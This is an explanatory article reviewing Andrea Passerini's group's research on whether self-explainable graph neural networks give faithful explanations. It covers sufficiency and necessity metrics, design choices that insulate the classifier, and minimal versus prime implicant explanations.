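# Andrea Passerini's group on the faithfulness of self-explainable graph neural networks

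## How self-explainable graph networks work and what faithful means

A self-explainable graph neural network takes a graph, such as a molecule's atoms and bonds, and returns a prediction and the part of the graph that supposedly justifies it. Drug discovery is one intended use, since a prediction of "toxic" alone gives a chemist little to check. Andrea Passerini's group at the University of Trento has tested whether the prediction depends on the part shown. Steve Azzolin led most of this work, and the co-authors include Antonio Longa and Stefano Teso at Trento and Sagar Malhotra at TU Wien.

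The group makes its argument in three papers. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) asked how to measure faithfulness and what hinders it. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) determined what kind of explanation the training procedure rewards. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) found explanations unrelated to how the model reached its answer. In their slides for the earliest paper, Azzolin and colleagues phrased the question common to all three as "How accurately does the explanation reflect the reasoning of the model?" Here, "reasoning" means only the computation from the graph to the label.

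### From message passing to built-in explanations

A graph neural network (GNN) starts from a graph whose nodes carry numbers. In a molecule the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds, and the numbers might encode the element and its charge. In each layer, every atom gathers the current vectors of the atoms bonded to it, pools them (by a sum or an average, say), and combines the result with its own vector through a learned function. For atom u at layer l:

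h(u, l) = update( h(u, l−1), aggregate of h(v, l−1) over all neighbours v of u )

After three layers of this message passing, an atom's vector depends on everything within three bonds of it. To classify the whole molecule, the network pools the atom vectors into one, and a final layer turns that vector into a probability for each label. Pooling mixes the contributions of individual atoms, so the output doesn't show which atoms mattered.

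Researchers first used post-hoc explainers, which take a trained network and look for a subgraph that accounts for its output. The well-known GNNExplainer, for example, learns a mask over the edges and node features. In *Towards Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network*, Dai and Wang (2021) objected that such explanations do not come from the network itself and can therefore misrepresent it. They built a network that predicts and explains in one pass, justifying a node's label by pointing to similar nodes with known labels. In *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, Miao, Liu and Li (2022) tested two post-hoc explainers on a set of mutagenic molecules. Both found good subgraphs within the first five to ten passes over the data, then lost them as further training lowered the loss. Results also varied widely depending on which network was being explained.

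The self-explainable GNNs (SE-GNNs) that the Trento group studies have two modules. An extractor e reads the graph G and selects a subgraph, the explanation R. A classifier g turns R into a label. The whole model is

f(G) = g(e(G)).

Suppose the task is to predict whether a molecule dissolves in water, and the molecule contains a hydroxy group (an oxygen with a hydrogen attached), which usually makes it soluble. The extractor gives every bond a relevance score between 0 and 1, though some models score atoms instead. The model then keeps either every bond that scores above a threshold or the k highest-scoring bonds. The part it keeps is the explanation, ideally the hydroxy group, and the rest of the molecule is the complement. The classifier predicts "soluble" from the explanation, and the chemist receives both the prediction and the explanation. The argument for trusting this arrangement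 is that if the classifier receives only the explanation, whatever it used must be in the explanation.

### GISST and GSAT

The model has to limit what the extractor selects, because it would still predict well if the extractor selected the entire molecule every time. Two designs impose this limit in different ways, and both recur throughout the group's experiments.

*Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) presents GISST, which was developed mostly at AstraZeneca. Its training loss adds two terms to the usual classification error. The first grows with the sum of the edges' relevance scores, so every edge the model marks as relevant raises the loss. The second is an entropy term meant to push scores towards 0 or 1. Node features get scores and penalties of the same kind.

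GSAT, the design of Miao and colleagues, charges for information. It rests on the information bottleneck, the principle that a good intermediate representation keeps what is informative about the label and as little else about the input as possible. The extractor runs a GNN over the whole input graph and computes a score p for each edge from the vectors of its two endpoints. During training, each edge then survives with probability p and drops out otherwise. The penalty per edge is

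p · log(p/r) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

where r is a constant, 0.7 by default. An edge with p = 0.7 costs nothing. An edge that always survives costs about 0.36, and one that never survives costs about 1.20. The extractor therefore leaves an edge at 0.7 unless the classifier's accuracy repays the cost of certainty, and the edges whose scores rise towards 1 form the explanation. Under idealised assumptions the GISST and GSAT losses both favour a smallest subgraph that still yields the right label, as Azzolin and colleagues proved in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*.

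Miao and colleagues tested GSAT's explanations against known answers. For the mutagenic molecules, they counted the nitro and amino groups as correct and measured how well the edge scores ranked those groups above everything else. GSAT scored 99.6 out of 100 on this measure and GNNExplainer scored 62, where chance gives 50. This tests plausibility, meaning how well an explanation matches what a person expects or a known correct answer. Plausibility is useful, but even a model that scores 99.6 could highlight the nitro group and still base its label on something else in the molecule.

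### Where the guarantee fails

The argument that whatever the classifier used must be in R has two holes in it.

Many SE-GNNs don't remove low-scoring edges when they predict. They multiply each message by the score of its edge, so an edge with a score of 0.2 still passes on a weaker message and is left out only of the explanation shown to the user. In GSAT, the scores of irrelevant edges settle near 0.7 rather than 0, so these edges still have considerable influence. GISST also weights the graph with its scores and extracts a subgraph afterwards for display.

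The other problem would remain even if the classifier were completely cut off from the graph outside R. The extractor reads the whole graph, so its choice of R can depend on parts outside R. Changing an atom far from the hydroxy group may lead the extractor to select a different fragment, from which the classifier infers a different label, even though that atom never appears in the explanation. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness*, Azzolin and colleagues make this point about any classifier, however well insulated. It applies more directly to GSAT than to GISST, where an edge's score depends only on the features of its two endpoints. They also explain that the guarantee would hold if the extractor returned the same R whatever happened to the rest of the graph and the classifier used only R. No penalty in either loss directly enforces that stability in the extractor.

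### Sufficiency, necessity and a score for each

Researchers therefore have to measure whether a given explanation is faithful. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if it is both strictly sufficient and strictly necessary. It is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph changes the model's output while the explanation stays fixed. It is strictly necessary if every change to the explanation changes the output while the rest of the graph stays fixed.

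Sufficiency alone would be too easy to satisfy. An explanation that covers the whole graph is automatically sufficient, because there is nothing outside it to change, but it is uninformative. Necessity favors leaving out irrelevant bonds, because changing them does not affect the prediction.

Almost no real explanation meets the strict conditions, so the group uses graded versions. One fixes a set of permitted changes, draws altered graphs from it at random, and averages how far the model's output moves. The scores are then

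sufficiency = exp(−average change when the complement varies)

necessity = 1 − exp(−average change when the explanation varies)

and faithfulness is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. In the group's 2025 experiments, the permitted changes to the complement were deleting random edges and swapping in the complement of another graph. For necessity they deleted random edges from the explanation. The choice matters a great deal, enough to reorder a ranking of models.

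Suppose each score is computed from eight altered graphs, as the group did, and each graph counts as 1 if its predicted label flips and 0 if it does not. If one of the eight changes to the complement flips the label, the average is 0.125 and sufficiency is exp(−0.125), or 0.88. If six of the eight changes to the explanation flip it, the average is 0.75 and necessity is 1 − exp(−0.75), or 0.53. The harmonic mean of the two scores is 0.66.

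That looks mediocre for an explanation that behaved well in 13 of 16 trials, but the formula limits the score. With a 0/1 measure of change, necessity cannot exceed 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, even if all eight changes to the explanation flip the label. Sufficiency cannot fall below 1/e, about 0.37, and a flawless explanation gets a faithfulness score of 0.77. The first version of *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, which uses the 0/1 measure, gives the top necessity score as 1, which its own formula does not allow. The experiments in *Reconsidering Faithfulness* use the L1 distance between full probability distributions over labels. If that distance is the plain sum of absolute differences, it can reach 2, which raises the ceiling on necessity to 0.86. Under either measure, the scores are not percentages of a perfect explanation, and scores based on different measures of change are not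 directly comparable.

The discussion so far concerns one graph at a time. A stricter definition of sufficiency requires every graph that contains the explanation to receive the same label, including graphs larger than the one being explained. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), a study of post-hoc explainers co-authored by Malhotra, shows how often real data make this impossible. In MUTAG, a standard set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, 14% of the molecules are contained whole in another molecule with the opposite label, so even the entire molecule is not a sufficient explanation. Nine of the ten datasets examined contain at least one such case. The Trento definition avoids the problem only if the permitted changes do not add parts that change the label.

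### The 2023 comparison with random subgraphs

*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, a short 2023 study by Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, gave experimental support to doubts about built-in explanations before the three Trento papers. The team was mostly from Aarhus University and included Teso but not Passerini.

The group trained three architectures, GISST, ProtGNN and PIGNN. ProtGNN and PIGNN compare the input with learned prototypes, which are typical examples of each class, and report the parts of the graph that triggered the match. PIGNN has two variants, +P and +T, which use different underlying prototype networks. Two of the four datasets contain real molecules: MUTAG, with 188 graphs, and BBBP, with 2,039 compounds labelled by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier. The other two, Ba2Motif and BaMS, each contain 1,000 synthetic graphs in which small planted shapes,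 such as a house or a wheel, determine the label. Each result is an average over five runs.

To compute their main measure, unfaithfulness, they delete everything outside the explanation, run the model on what remains, and convert the shift in the label probabilities into a number between 0 and 1, where 0 is best. This amounts to one minus a sufficiency score in which the only permitted change is that deletion. They also added a useful baseline by scoring a random subgraph of the same size as each explanation.

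| Dataset | GISST | PIGNN+P | PIGNN+T | ProtGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.27 |
| MUTAG | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Ba2Motif | 0.13 / 0.32 | 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.03 / 0.08 | – |
| BaMS | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.13 / 0.30 | – |

*Unfaithfulness of the model's explanation / of a random subgraph of equal size; lower is better. Christiansen and colleagues left out ProtGNN on the synthetic sets, where its accuracy was poor.*

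The explanations beat random subgraphs in nine of the fourteen pairings, tied in two and lost in three. A good result on one dataset did not always carry over to another. PIGNN+P had an unfaithfulness of 0.07 on BBBP, against 0.16 for random subgraphs. On Ba2Motif it classified every graph correctly but scored 0.50, worse than the 0.42 for random subgraphs. Removing the explanation from the Ba2Motif input changed whether the model predicted the right label in only about 1% of cases, against 50% when a random subgraph was removed, so PIGNN+P was relying mostly on parts of the graph outside its explanation.

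ProtGNN's perfect score of 0.00 on MUTAG, by contrast, looks better than it is, because random subgraphs also scored 0.00. The label probabilities hardly changed whichever subgraph the model received, so the score gives no information about the choice of subgraph. On a coarser measure, which counts changes in whether the prediction is correct, ProtGNN's explanations did better than random ones, at 0.10 against 0.18 (lower is better).

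Some of the paper's text conflicts with its own definitions and figures. It describes the models as better at producing necessary explanations than sufficient ones, but by the paper's definitions the good scores, as low as 0.00 and 0.07, are on the measures of sufficiency. The best necessity score was 0.58 out of 1. The text also describes GISST as 45% worse than random on BaMS, but that gap fits the BBBP figures, not the BaMS ones.

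It is less clear how far this applies to models of the form g(e(G)). Of the three models, only GISST has that form, and its scores varied so much between runs that most of its differences from random could be noise. On BBBP, for example, it scored 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.15. For the prototype models, Christiansen and colleagues suggested that a model may be faithful to its prototypes, but that this faithfulness is lost when the software translates a prototype match back into atoms and bonds. GISST has no prototypes, and they left the causes in other architectures to later work.

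## Why faithfulness scores disagree and when a faithful explanation is useful

A chemist who wants to know whether the highlighted hydroxy group decided a "soluble" prediction can choose from at least seven published faithfulness scores. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness*, Azzolin and colleagues showed that all seven work by changing part of the graph, running the model again, and measuring how much the output changes. The scores differ in which changes to the graph they allow and in how they measure the change in output.

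| Metric | Estimates | Permitted change | Measure of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | sufficiency | set all features in the complement to zero | KL divergence |
| Fid− | sufficiency | delete the whole complement | change in probability of the predicted label |
| RFid− | sufficiency | delete random edges of the complement | change in probability of the predicted label |
| PS | sufficiency | multiply the complement by its relevance scores | whether the predicted label stays the same |
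| Fid+ | necessity | delete the whole explanation | change in probability of the predicted label |
| RFid+ | necessity | delete random edges of the explanation | change in probability of the predicted label |
| PN | necessity | multiply the explanation by its relevance scores | whether the predicted label changes |

*KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.*

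Suppose a model still predicts "soluble" when a few bonds outside the hydroxy group are deleted, but switches to "insoluble" when everything outside the group is deleted. The explanation then gets a nearly perfect score from RFid− with light deletion and a poor one from Fid−. Proposition 1 of the paper generalises this. If even one altered graph contains the explanation and gets a completely different output, a metric that uses only that graph gives the worst possible score, while a metric that never uses it can give the best.

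Faithfulness scores can disagree only because they measure the change in a model's output differently. For example, a model with three labels might give "soluble" and "insoluble" a probability of 0.5 each. If a change to the complement moves the 0.5 from "insoluble" to "unstable", a metric that tracks only the probability of "soluble" registers no change, but the KL divergence is infinite.

Azzolin and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by comparing models on Motif2, a set of 24,000 synthetic graphs. Each graph joins a base, such as a ladder or a tree, to one of three small motifs, and the motif alone determines the label. GSAT scored 78 out of 100 for sufficiency and LECI, a two-module model designed to cope with unfamiliar data, scored 81 when the permitted changes included both deleting random edges and swapping in another graph's complement. When only deletion was permitted,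 GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82, reversing their ranking.

Those gaps of two or three points are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the swap is weak evidence on its own. The ranking changed much more when the group used graphs with bases that had not appeared in training. CIGA, another model designed for unfamiliar data, went from last place with a score of 65 to first with 85. On CMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits converted to graphs, the order of the three models never changed.

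A faithfulness score therefore means little unless its publisher also states the permitted changes and the measure. Azzolin and colleagues give the example of a bank that certifies its own explanations and could pick the settings that give them the best scores. They recommend strict settings for high-stakes uses, since an explanation that withstands every change to the complement also withstands deletions. Looser settings suit cases where nobody expects hostile or unusual inputs.

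### Making necessity depend on explanation size

Necessity is supposed to penalise an explanation for including edges that the model doesn't use, but Fid+, PN and RFid+ don't do this (Proposition 2).

When a one-layer GNN labels the first node in a long chain, only the edge to the second node can affect the label. One explanation might contain only this edge, and another the whole chain. Fid+ deletes the explanation, which isolates the first node in both cases, so both explanations get the same score. PN also scores them equally when relevance scores are all 0 or 1. RFid+ deletes each edge independently. If the deletion probability is 0.3, the edge that matters disappears 30% of the time, however many irrelevant edges the explanation includes.

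The group's fix is to delete a fixed number of edges, b, chosen at random from the explanation. If only one edge is relevant and b = 1, the chance of deleting that edge is 1/2 in a two-edge explanation and 1/10 in a ten-edge one. If deleting the relevant edge always flips the label and deleting any other edge never does, the necessity scores under the 0/1 measure are 0.39 and 0.10.

Azzolin and colleagues set b as a share of the average graph size in the dataset, which makes it the same for every graph (Proposition 3). This avoids two problems. Deleting half of each explanation would make the relevant edge disappear half the time, whether the explanation had two edges or ten. If b were instead ten per cent of each input graph, it would be one edge for a 10-edge graph and two for a 20-edge graph, so the same two-edge explanation would lose its relevant edge half the time in the smaller graph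 and always in the larger.

The group tested the new metric on GSAT's explanations for Motif2 by enlarging each explanation from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. The larger explanations scored slightly better on RFid+, which rose from 18 to 21, but worse on the new metric, which fell from 54 to 34.

The settings may exaggerate that contrast. The budget was 30% of the average graph, so in a graph of average size the new metric removed all of the smaller explanation but only a third of the larger one. With budgets of 3% and 5%, the new score still fell as GSAT's explanations grew, so the effect doesn't depend on the budget matching the smaller explanation's size. But a metric with a fixed budget cannot distinguish between explanations smaller than that budget, because it deletes them whole, as Fid+ does.

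Penalising size also doesn't make a metric fully reliable. In their 2026 paper, Azzolin and colleagues found that both this necessity score and their own sufficiency score accept some explanations unrelated to the prediction.

### When only the whole graph is faithful

Proposition 4 shows that for ordinary GNNs, which have no separate extractor, a perfect faithfulness score can be worthless even if the metric is sound. Training or selecting these models for the highest possible faithfulness is therefore not always useful.

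The result applies to injective networks, which never give two different inputs the same output probabilities. Changing any atom or bond therefore changes the probability of "soluble", even if only from 0.9000 to 0.8999. Under strict sufficiency, changes outside the explanation must leave the probabilities exactly the same, so the explanation has to include everything that influences the output. The only strictly faithful explanation is then the whole molecule if the network classifies molecules, or everything within L steps of the node if a network with L layers classifies single nodes.

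This explanation doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so a network trained to predict toxicity and another trained to predict solubility would get the same one.

The proposition applies to two-label tasks under two further conditions. First, the measure must register changes in probability. If it registers only changes in the predicted label, a drop from 0.9000 to 0.8999 doesn't count, and a smaller explanation may qualify as strictly faithful. Second, the permitted changes must not add anything to the graph. If additions are allowed, an added fragment might always push the model to the other label, so there may be no strictly faithful explanation.

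Researchers want GNNs to be close to injective because a network that maps two different molecules to the same output can't tell them apart. Azzolin and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between how well a network can distinguish graphs and how useful its strictly faithful explanations are.

Trained networks are probably far from injective. ReLU, a common operation, replaces every negative number with zero and so erases differences between inputs. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started from random node features or random edges and adjusted them until a trained GNN's internal activations nearly matched those for a real graph. The resulting graphs differed greatly from the originals. This doesn't contradict the proposition, because the activations matched only approximately, but it suggests that a trained network can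 be almost insensitive to much of its input.

That fits Azzolin and colleagues' own qualification that anyone who gives up strict faithfulness can look for an explanation that is faithful enough and still smaller than the whole graph. Proposition 4 is thus a reason not to aim for a perfect score on an ordinary GNN, but it doesn't make the graded scores any less useful.

Self-explainable GNNs can avoid the problem if the extractor is perfectly stable and the classifier uses only the explanation. If the classifier is also injective, every change to the hydroxy group alters the output, so the group alone is a strictly faithful explanation. Azzolin and colleagues regard this more as a blueprint than a usable design, partly because it is doubtful that training can produce an injective classifier.

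### Four ways to insulate the classifier

Existing models don't meet those conditions. In 2023, Christiansen and colleagues found that built-in explanations sometimes did no better than random subgraphs. The Trento group looked for causes in the architecture and identified four design choices that reduce how much information flows from the complement to the classifier.

- Hard scores set the relevance of everything outside the explanation to exactly zero, so that no weakened messages get through.
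- Explanation readout restricts the final pooling step to the explanation. In practice the group multiplied each atom's vector by the average score of its bonds, which shrinks the contribution of irrelevant atoms without always removing it.
- Content features give the classifier the raw description of each atom. Some models pass on the extractor's vectors instead, which already contain information about surrounding atoms.
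- Local aggregation does without virtual nodes, which are artificial nodes linked to every atom. Through a virtual node, information can travel between any two atoms in two steps.

GISST, GSAT and RAGE, the three self-explainable models in the experiments, originally had neither hard scores nor explanation readout. The group added the missing features to these models and to LECI, CIGA and a second version of GSAT, which they tested on unfamiliar data. They scored each model at three explanation sizes and kept the best faithfulness score.

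| Model and dataset | Added feature | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGA, Motif2 (new bases) | explanation readout | 46 → 45 | 38 → 54 |
| GSAT, Motif2 (new bases) | explanation readout | 75 → 59 | 58 → 60 |
| RAGE, Motif-Size | explanation readout | 74 → 71 | 63 → 55 |
| GSAT, Motif2 | hard scores | 92 → 53 | 61 → 24 |
| RAGE, BBBP | hard scores | 82 → 84 | 33 → 46 |
| CIGA, CMNIST | content features | 23 → 13 | 36 → 49 |
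| LECI, CMNIST | local aggregation | 26 → 46 | 48 → 57 |
| LECI, CMNIST | all but content features, which it had | 26 → 75 | 48 → 61 |

*Selected results of Azzolin and colleagues, averaged over five training runs. Motif-Size resembles Motif2.*

Explanation readout was the most dependable addition. It raised faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases, left it unchanged in four and lowered it once, for RAGE on Motif-Size. But half of those gains were four points or less, often within the variation between runs.

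The count of 15 also omits two datasets, LBAPcore (molecules) and SST2 (sentences converted to graphs), on which explanation readout lowered faithfulness in four of six cases. Azzolin and colleagues set them aside because the models gave nearly every edge the same score and an ordinary GNN was about as accurate, so there may be no small decisive subgraph to find. In SST2, a language model computes each word's features from the whole sentence, and no insulation inside the GNN can undo that mixing.

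Hard scores are in theory the most direct remedy, but their results were the most erratic. With them, RAGE improved in both accuracy and faithfulness on every dataset. GSAT's accuracy on Motif2 fell from 92% to 53%, and its accuracy on the training data also collapsed, so the network had failed to learn the task. Training works by small adjustments, which are hard to make to a score that can only be 0 or 1. The group used a standard workaround, with binary scores for the prediction and continuous ones for the learning step, but it wasn't enough for GSAT.

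Some losses of accuracy are less worrying because they come from badly chosen explanations. On Motif2, GSAT's explanations overlapped with the true motif by only about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that relies more heavily on such explanations will predict worse, even though it is more faithful.

None of these features stops the extractor from changing its selection when an irrelevant part of the molecule changes. Azzolin and colleagues suggested several training methods that might help, such as using altered copies of each graph, but left them to later work.

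Another group has since studied the problem. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fed each explanation back into the model and checked whether the extractor selected the same part again. Often it didn't, and most of the instability was in edges that the known correct answers mark as unimportant. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced this to message passing. Weakening or removing some edges changes the messages that reach nearby nodes, and the extractor computes its scores from those nodes.

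The earlier of these papers adds a training penalty on the difference between the two selections. If the extractor returns R when given R, then f(R) = g(e(R)) = g(R) = f(G), so deleting the whole complement leaves the prediction unchanged. Tai and colleagues report that the penalty made explanations more stable and closer to the known answers. However, it enforces consistency only under this deletion, so an extractor could still change its selection when another molecule's complement replaces the original.

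### Faithfulness and unfamiliar data

An unstable or leaky model also causes a practical problem unrelated to explaining predictions to users. Some two-module GNNs, including LECI and CIGA, are designed to predict accurately on new kinds of data. Their designers assume that each graph contains an invariant subgraph, which determines the label in all data, and a remainder that varies between data sources. In Motif2, the motif is invariant and the base varies. The extractor is meant to find the motif, and researchers typically judge it by how well it does so.

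Proposition 5 states that even if the extractor finds the motif perfectly, the prediction isn't invariant unless the explanation is also strictly sufficient. Without strict sufficiency, by definition, some change to the base alters the model's output, and the base is the part that varies between sources. The argument follows almost directly from the definitions, but it identifies a requirement that the usual evaluation leaves out. Confirming strict sufficiency would require trying every permitted change, though a single change that alters the output is enough to refute it.

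Theorem 1 turns this into a bound on how much the average probability a model gives to the correct label can differ between familiar and unfamiliar data. The difference is at most the sum of three errors, each counted on both sets of data: how far the selected subgraph's structure is from the true invariant one, how far its node features are, and how much the output changes when the complement changes. The first two errors are multiplied by constants that reflect how sensitive the model is to changes in its input. If all three errors are small, a model that does well on familiar data will also do well on unfamiliar data. The bound doesn't include necessity, so it doesn't penalise an explanation that covers too much.

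The bound is more useful as a list of what to check than as a calculation. The group couldn't measure the error in the node features, because the datasets don't record which features are invariant, and 11 of the 13 published methods they reviewed don't account for it. One step of the proof also assumes that the model's output on the explanation alone equals its average output over altered complements, which may not be true of a trained network.

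Azzolin and colleagues tested LECI, CIGA and GSAT on three synthetic motif datasets. They added each model's faithfulness to a score for how well its explanations matched the true motif, and compared the sum with the drop in the probability of the correct label on unfamiliar data. The correlation was −0.83 (p = 0.01), so models with higher combined scores tended to have smaller drops. With accuracy in place of probability, it was −0.74 (p = 0.02). Both correlations come from nine points and three architectures, and because the two scores were added together, we can't tell how much of the effect is due to faithfulness. CIGA's explanations tended to match the motif better than GSAT's but were less sufficient, and the two models' outputs shifted by comparable amounts on unfamiliar data.

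## What the training objective asks an explanation to be

In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues show that the training loss of GISST and GSAT is lowest when the explanation is minimal, meaning a smallest part of the graph that gets the same label as the whole graph. This is a good target when the label depends on one functional group, but a poor one when it depends on the whole molecule.

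### Why the loss is lowest at a smallest subgraph

The proof (Theorem 3.2) assumes that the model predicts every label correctly and that the classifier g returns the true label of any graph, including a small fragment. It also assumes that edges in the explanation have a relevance score of 1, while all other edges have a score of 0 in GISST or the constant r in GSAT.

Under these assumptions the classification error is already as low as it can be, and GISST's entropy term is zero. Only the charge for the explanation's size remains:

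GISST: λ · |R| / |E|

GSAT: λ · |R| · log(1/r)

Here |R| is the number of edges in the explanation R, |E| is the number in the whole graph, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With r at 0.7 and λ at 1, GSAT's penalty is 0.71 for an explanation with two bonds and 1.78 for an explanation with five. Dropping a bond always lowers the loss if the label stays the same, so the loss reaches its minimum only when R is as small as it can be without changing the label.

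Assuming perfect accuracy also avoids the question of how to choose λ. If λ were zero, the model could return the entire molecule without penalty, and a very high λ would favor tiny, useless explanations over accuracy.

The assumption about the classifier is the most demanding. Training tests g only on the subgraphs the extractor selects, so g may not label other fragments correctly. The group's 2026 paper shows that without this assumption an explanation can be unrelated to how the model inferred the label.

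In practice, training also tends to stop short of the minimum. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied why the same model gives different explanations for the same graph when trained from different random starting points. They blamed redundant edges, which survive because the penalties on size are too weak. The theorem therefore describes what these losses reward, but a trained model may return a larger explanation.

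In the published abstract, Azzolin and colleagues limit the result to "some popular SE-GNNs" because other designs optimise for something other than size. They expect the result to extend to many post-hoc explainers, including GNNExplainer, that also search for a smallest subgraph.

### Minimal and prime implicant explanations

A subgraph R is a minimal explanation of the prediction f(G) if

- R is part of G, or G itself;
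- f(R) = f(G);
- no smaller subgraph of G gets that label.

The first version of the paper used the name "trivial explanations" for these. Azzolin and colleagues compared them with prime implicant (PI) explanations, which researchers had studied mainly for tables and images. R is a PI explanation if

- R is part of G, or G itself;
- every graph that contains R and lies within G gets the label f(G);
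- no smaller part of R has this property.

A minimal explanation only has to give the right label when we remove the rest of the graph, whereas a PI explanation has to keep that label whichever parts we add back.

Two models that have learned different rules both give a positive label to a triangle with nodes a, b and c. The first gives that label to any graph with at least one edge, and the second to any graph with no isolated nodes.

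The subgraph containing only the edge ab and its two endpoints satisfies both "some edge exists" and "no node is isolated". Leaving aside the empty graph, no smaller subgraph satisfies either rule, because a single node has no edge. One edge is therefore a minimal explanation under both rules.

The two rules have different PI explanations. Under "some edge exists", one edge is enough, because the edge ab is still there whatever we add. Under "no node is isolated", adding the node c to ab without c's edges leaves c isolated and flips the label, so we need a second edge. Any two edges, such as ab and bc, touch all three nodes, so nothing we add can isolate a node, and the PI explanations are the three pairs of edges.

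Someone who receives the edge ab from each model can't tell the two rules apart, even with more examples, because the rules have the same set of minimal explanations on every graph where they give the same label (Theorem 3.4). These are all the single edges for a positive label and all the single nodes for a negative one. Pooling explanations over a whole dataset to summarise a model, as some methods do, doesn't remove the ambiguity. In a summary for lay readers, Azzolin and colleagues warned that these models might "give the same explanation for different reasons".

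PI explanations are at least as informative as minimal explanations when we collect them over all graphs with a given label. Any minimal explanation, treated as a graph, is its own PI explanation, so the collection of PI explanations includes every minimal one (Proposition 4.3). Two models with the same PI explanations therefore have the same minimal ones, but the triangle example shows that models with the same minimal explanations can have different PI explanations.

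Minimal explanations can also identify the wrong node. Suppose nodes a and b share an edge and node c has none, so the label under "no node is isolated" is negative. A user would expect the explanation to be c. But node a, taken without its edge, is also isolated and gets the same negative label, so by the definition it is as good an explanation as c.

### Rules that only look for a pattern

Minimal explanations and PI explanations agree on positive predictions when a rule depends only on whether some pattern exists (Theorem 4.2). Suppose a model predicts "soluble" whenever a molecule contains a hydroxy group. The smallest subgraph that gets this label is one hydroxy group. Adding atoms doesn't change the label, because the group is still there, but removing part of the group does. The minimal explanation is therefore also a PI explanation.

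This covers motif detection, which many SE-GNN benchmarks test and which chemists use to screen molecules for toxic fragments. For such tasks the theorem is an argument for SE-GNNs, because the explanation that minimises the loss is also provably sufficient.

The argument requires the pattern to consist of things that are present. If the pattern is two atoms with no bond between them, adding a bond can destroy it. The theorem in the paper's first version doesn't exclude that case, although its proof relies on the pattern remaining after every addition.

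Explanations of negative predictions are less informative, even for motifs. If a molecule has no hydroxy group, none of its fragments has one either, so any single atom is a minimal explanation of "insoluble". That atom is also a PI explanation, but it gives the chemist no information about the molecule.

### Full sufficiency with zero necessity

A minimal explanation can be correct and still get a faithfulness score of zero (Theorem 5.2). For the rule "some edge exists", one edge of the triangle has a sufficiency of 1, because no change to the other edges affects the label. Its necessity is 0, because deleting it leaves two edges that give the same label. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so it is also 0.

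The same thing happens with a molecule that has two hydroxy groups when one is enough for the prediction "soluble". Highlighting one group correctly and concisely shows what is enough for the prediction, but it misleads a chemist who wants to make the molecule insoluble, because removing only that group doesn't change the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues describe minimality and faithfulness as fundamentally misaligned, since a minimal explanation shows one sufficient cause and a faithful one shows all of them.

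So the explanation is incomplete for some purposes, but the zero also shows a weakness in the score. A fragment unrelated to solubility also has zero necessity, so the harmonic mean gives it the same overall score, even though its sufficiency is lower. Evaluators need both component scores to tell an incomplete explanation from an irrelevant one, and a low combined score is not enough to show that training went wrong.

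Two propositions generalise the example for changes that only delete parts of the graph. An explanation has full sufficiency exactly when it contains a PI explanation (Proposition 5.3). It has non-zero necessity exactly when it overlaps with every PI explanation of the whole graph (Proposition 5.4). Under "some edge exists", every edge is a PI explanation, so only an explanation that includes all the edges has non-zero necessity.

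The necessity condition appears to be misprinted in the first version of the paper, where it mentions only the PI explanations inside R. A single edge would meet that condition, since the only PI explanation inside it is the edge itself, yet its necessity is zero. The proof makes sense only if the condition refers to the PI explanations of the whole graph. If R does not overlap with one of them, that explanation remains after any deletion within R and keeps the label unchanged. If R overlaps with all of them, the graph without R contains no PI explanation, so some deletion within R must change the label.

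An explanation's necessity score also depends on which deletions are permitted. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness*, the score is computed by deleting a fixed number of edges. If that number is one, even an explanation that covers the whole triangle has zero necessity under the rule "some edge exists", because other edges remain.

### What better explanations would cost

Azzolin and colleagues advise against simply training models to produce PI or faithful explanations, because both can be very large. If the classification rule is "no node is isolated", a PI explanation must touch every node, so it needs at least 50 edges for a graph with 100 nodes. If the rule is "some edge exists", the explanation with the best faithfulness score is the whole graph.

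Both kinds are also intractable to find and check in general. Confirming that an explanation is sufficient requires running the model on every subgraph of the input that contains the explanation. If 30 edges lie outside the explanation, there are more than a billion such subgraphs, even counting only edge removals.

For some rules, no subgraph is a good explanation. Suppose a model gives a positive label when a graph has at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and the input has 60 red and 40 blue. One red node is a minimal explanation, since it outnumbers zero blue nodes. A PI explanation consists of 40 red nodes, enough to match all the blue nodes if they are added back. The rule itself, stated in one sentence, is clearer than either subgraph.

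### Adding a channel for readable rules

The group proposes the Dual-Channel GNN, which adds a simple, readable model, the rule channel, to an SE-GNN. The SE-GNN handles motifs, while the rule channel handles properties that depend on node features and not on edges. In the experiments, the rule channel was a linear model that added up the feature vectors of all nodes, multiplied the total by learned weights, and converted the result into a number between 0 and 1. When the features encode colour, the total gives the numbers of red and blue nodes. If the learned weights are equal and opposite and the constant term is near zero, the model has learned "at least as many red as blue".

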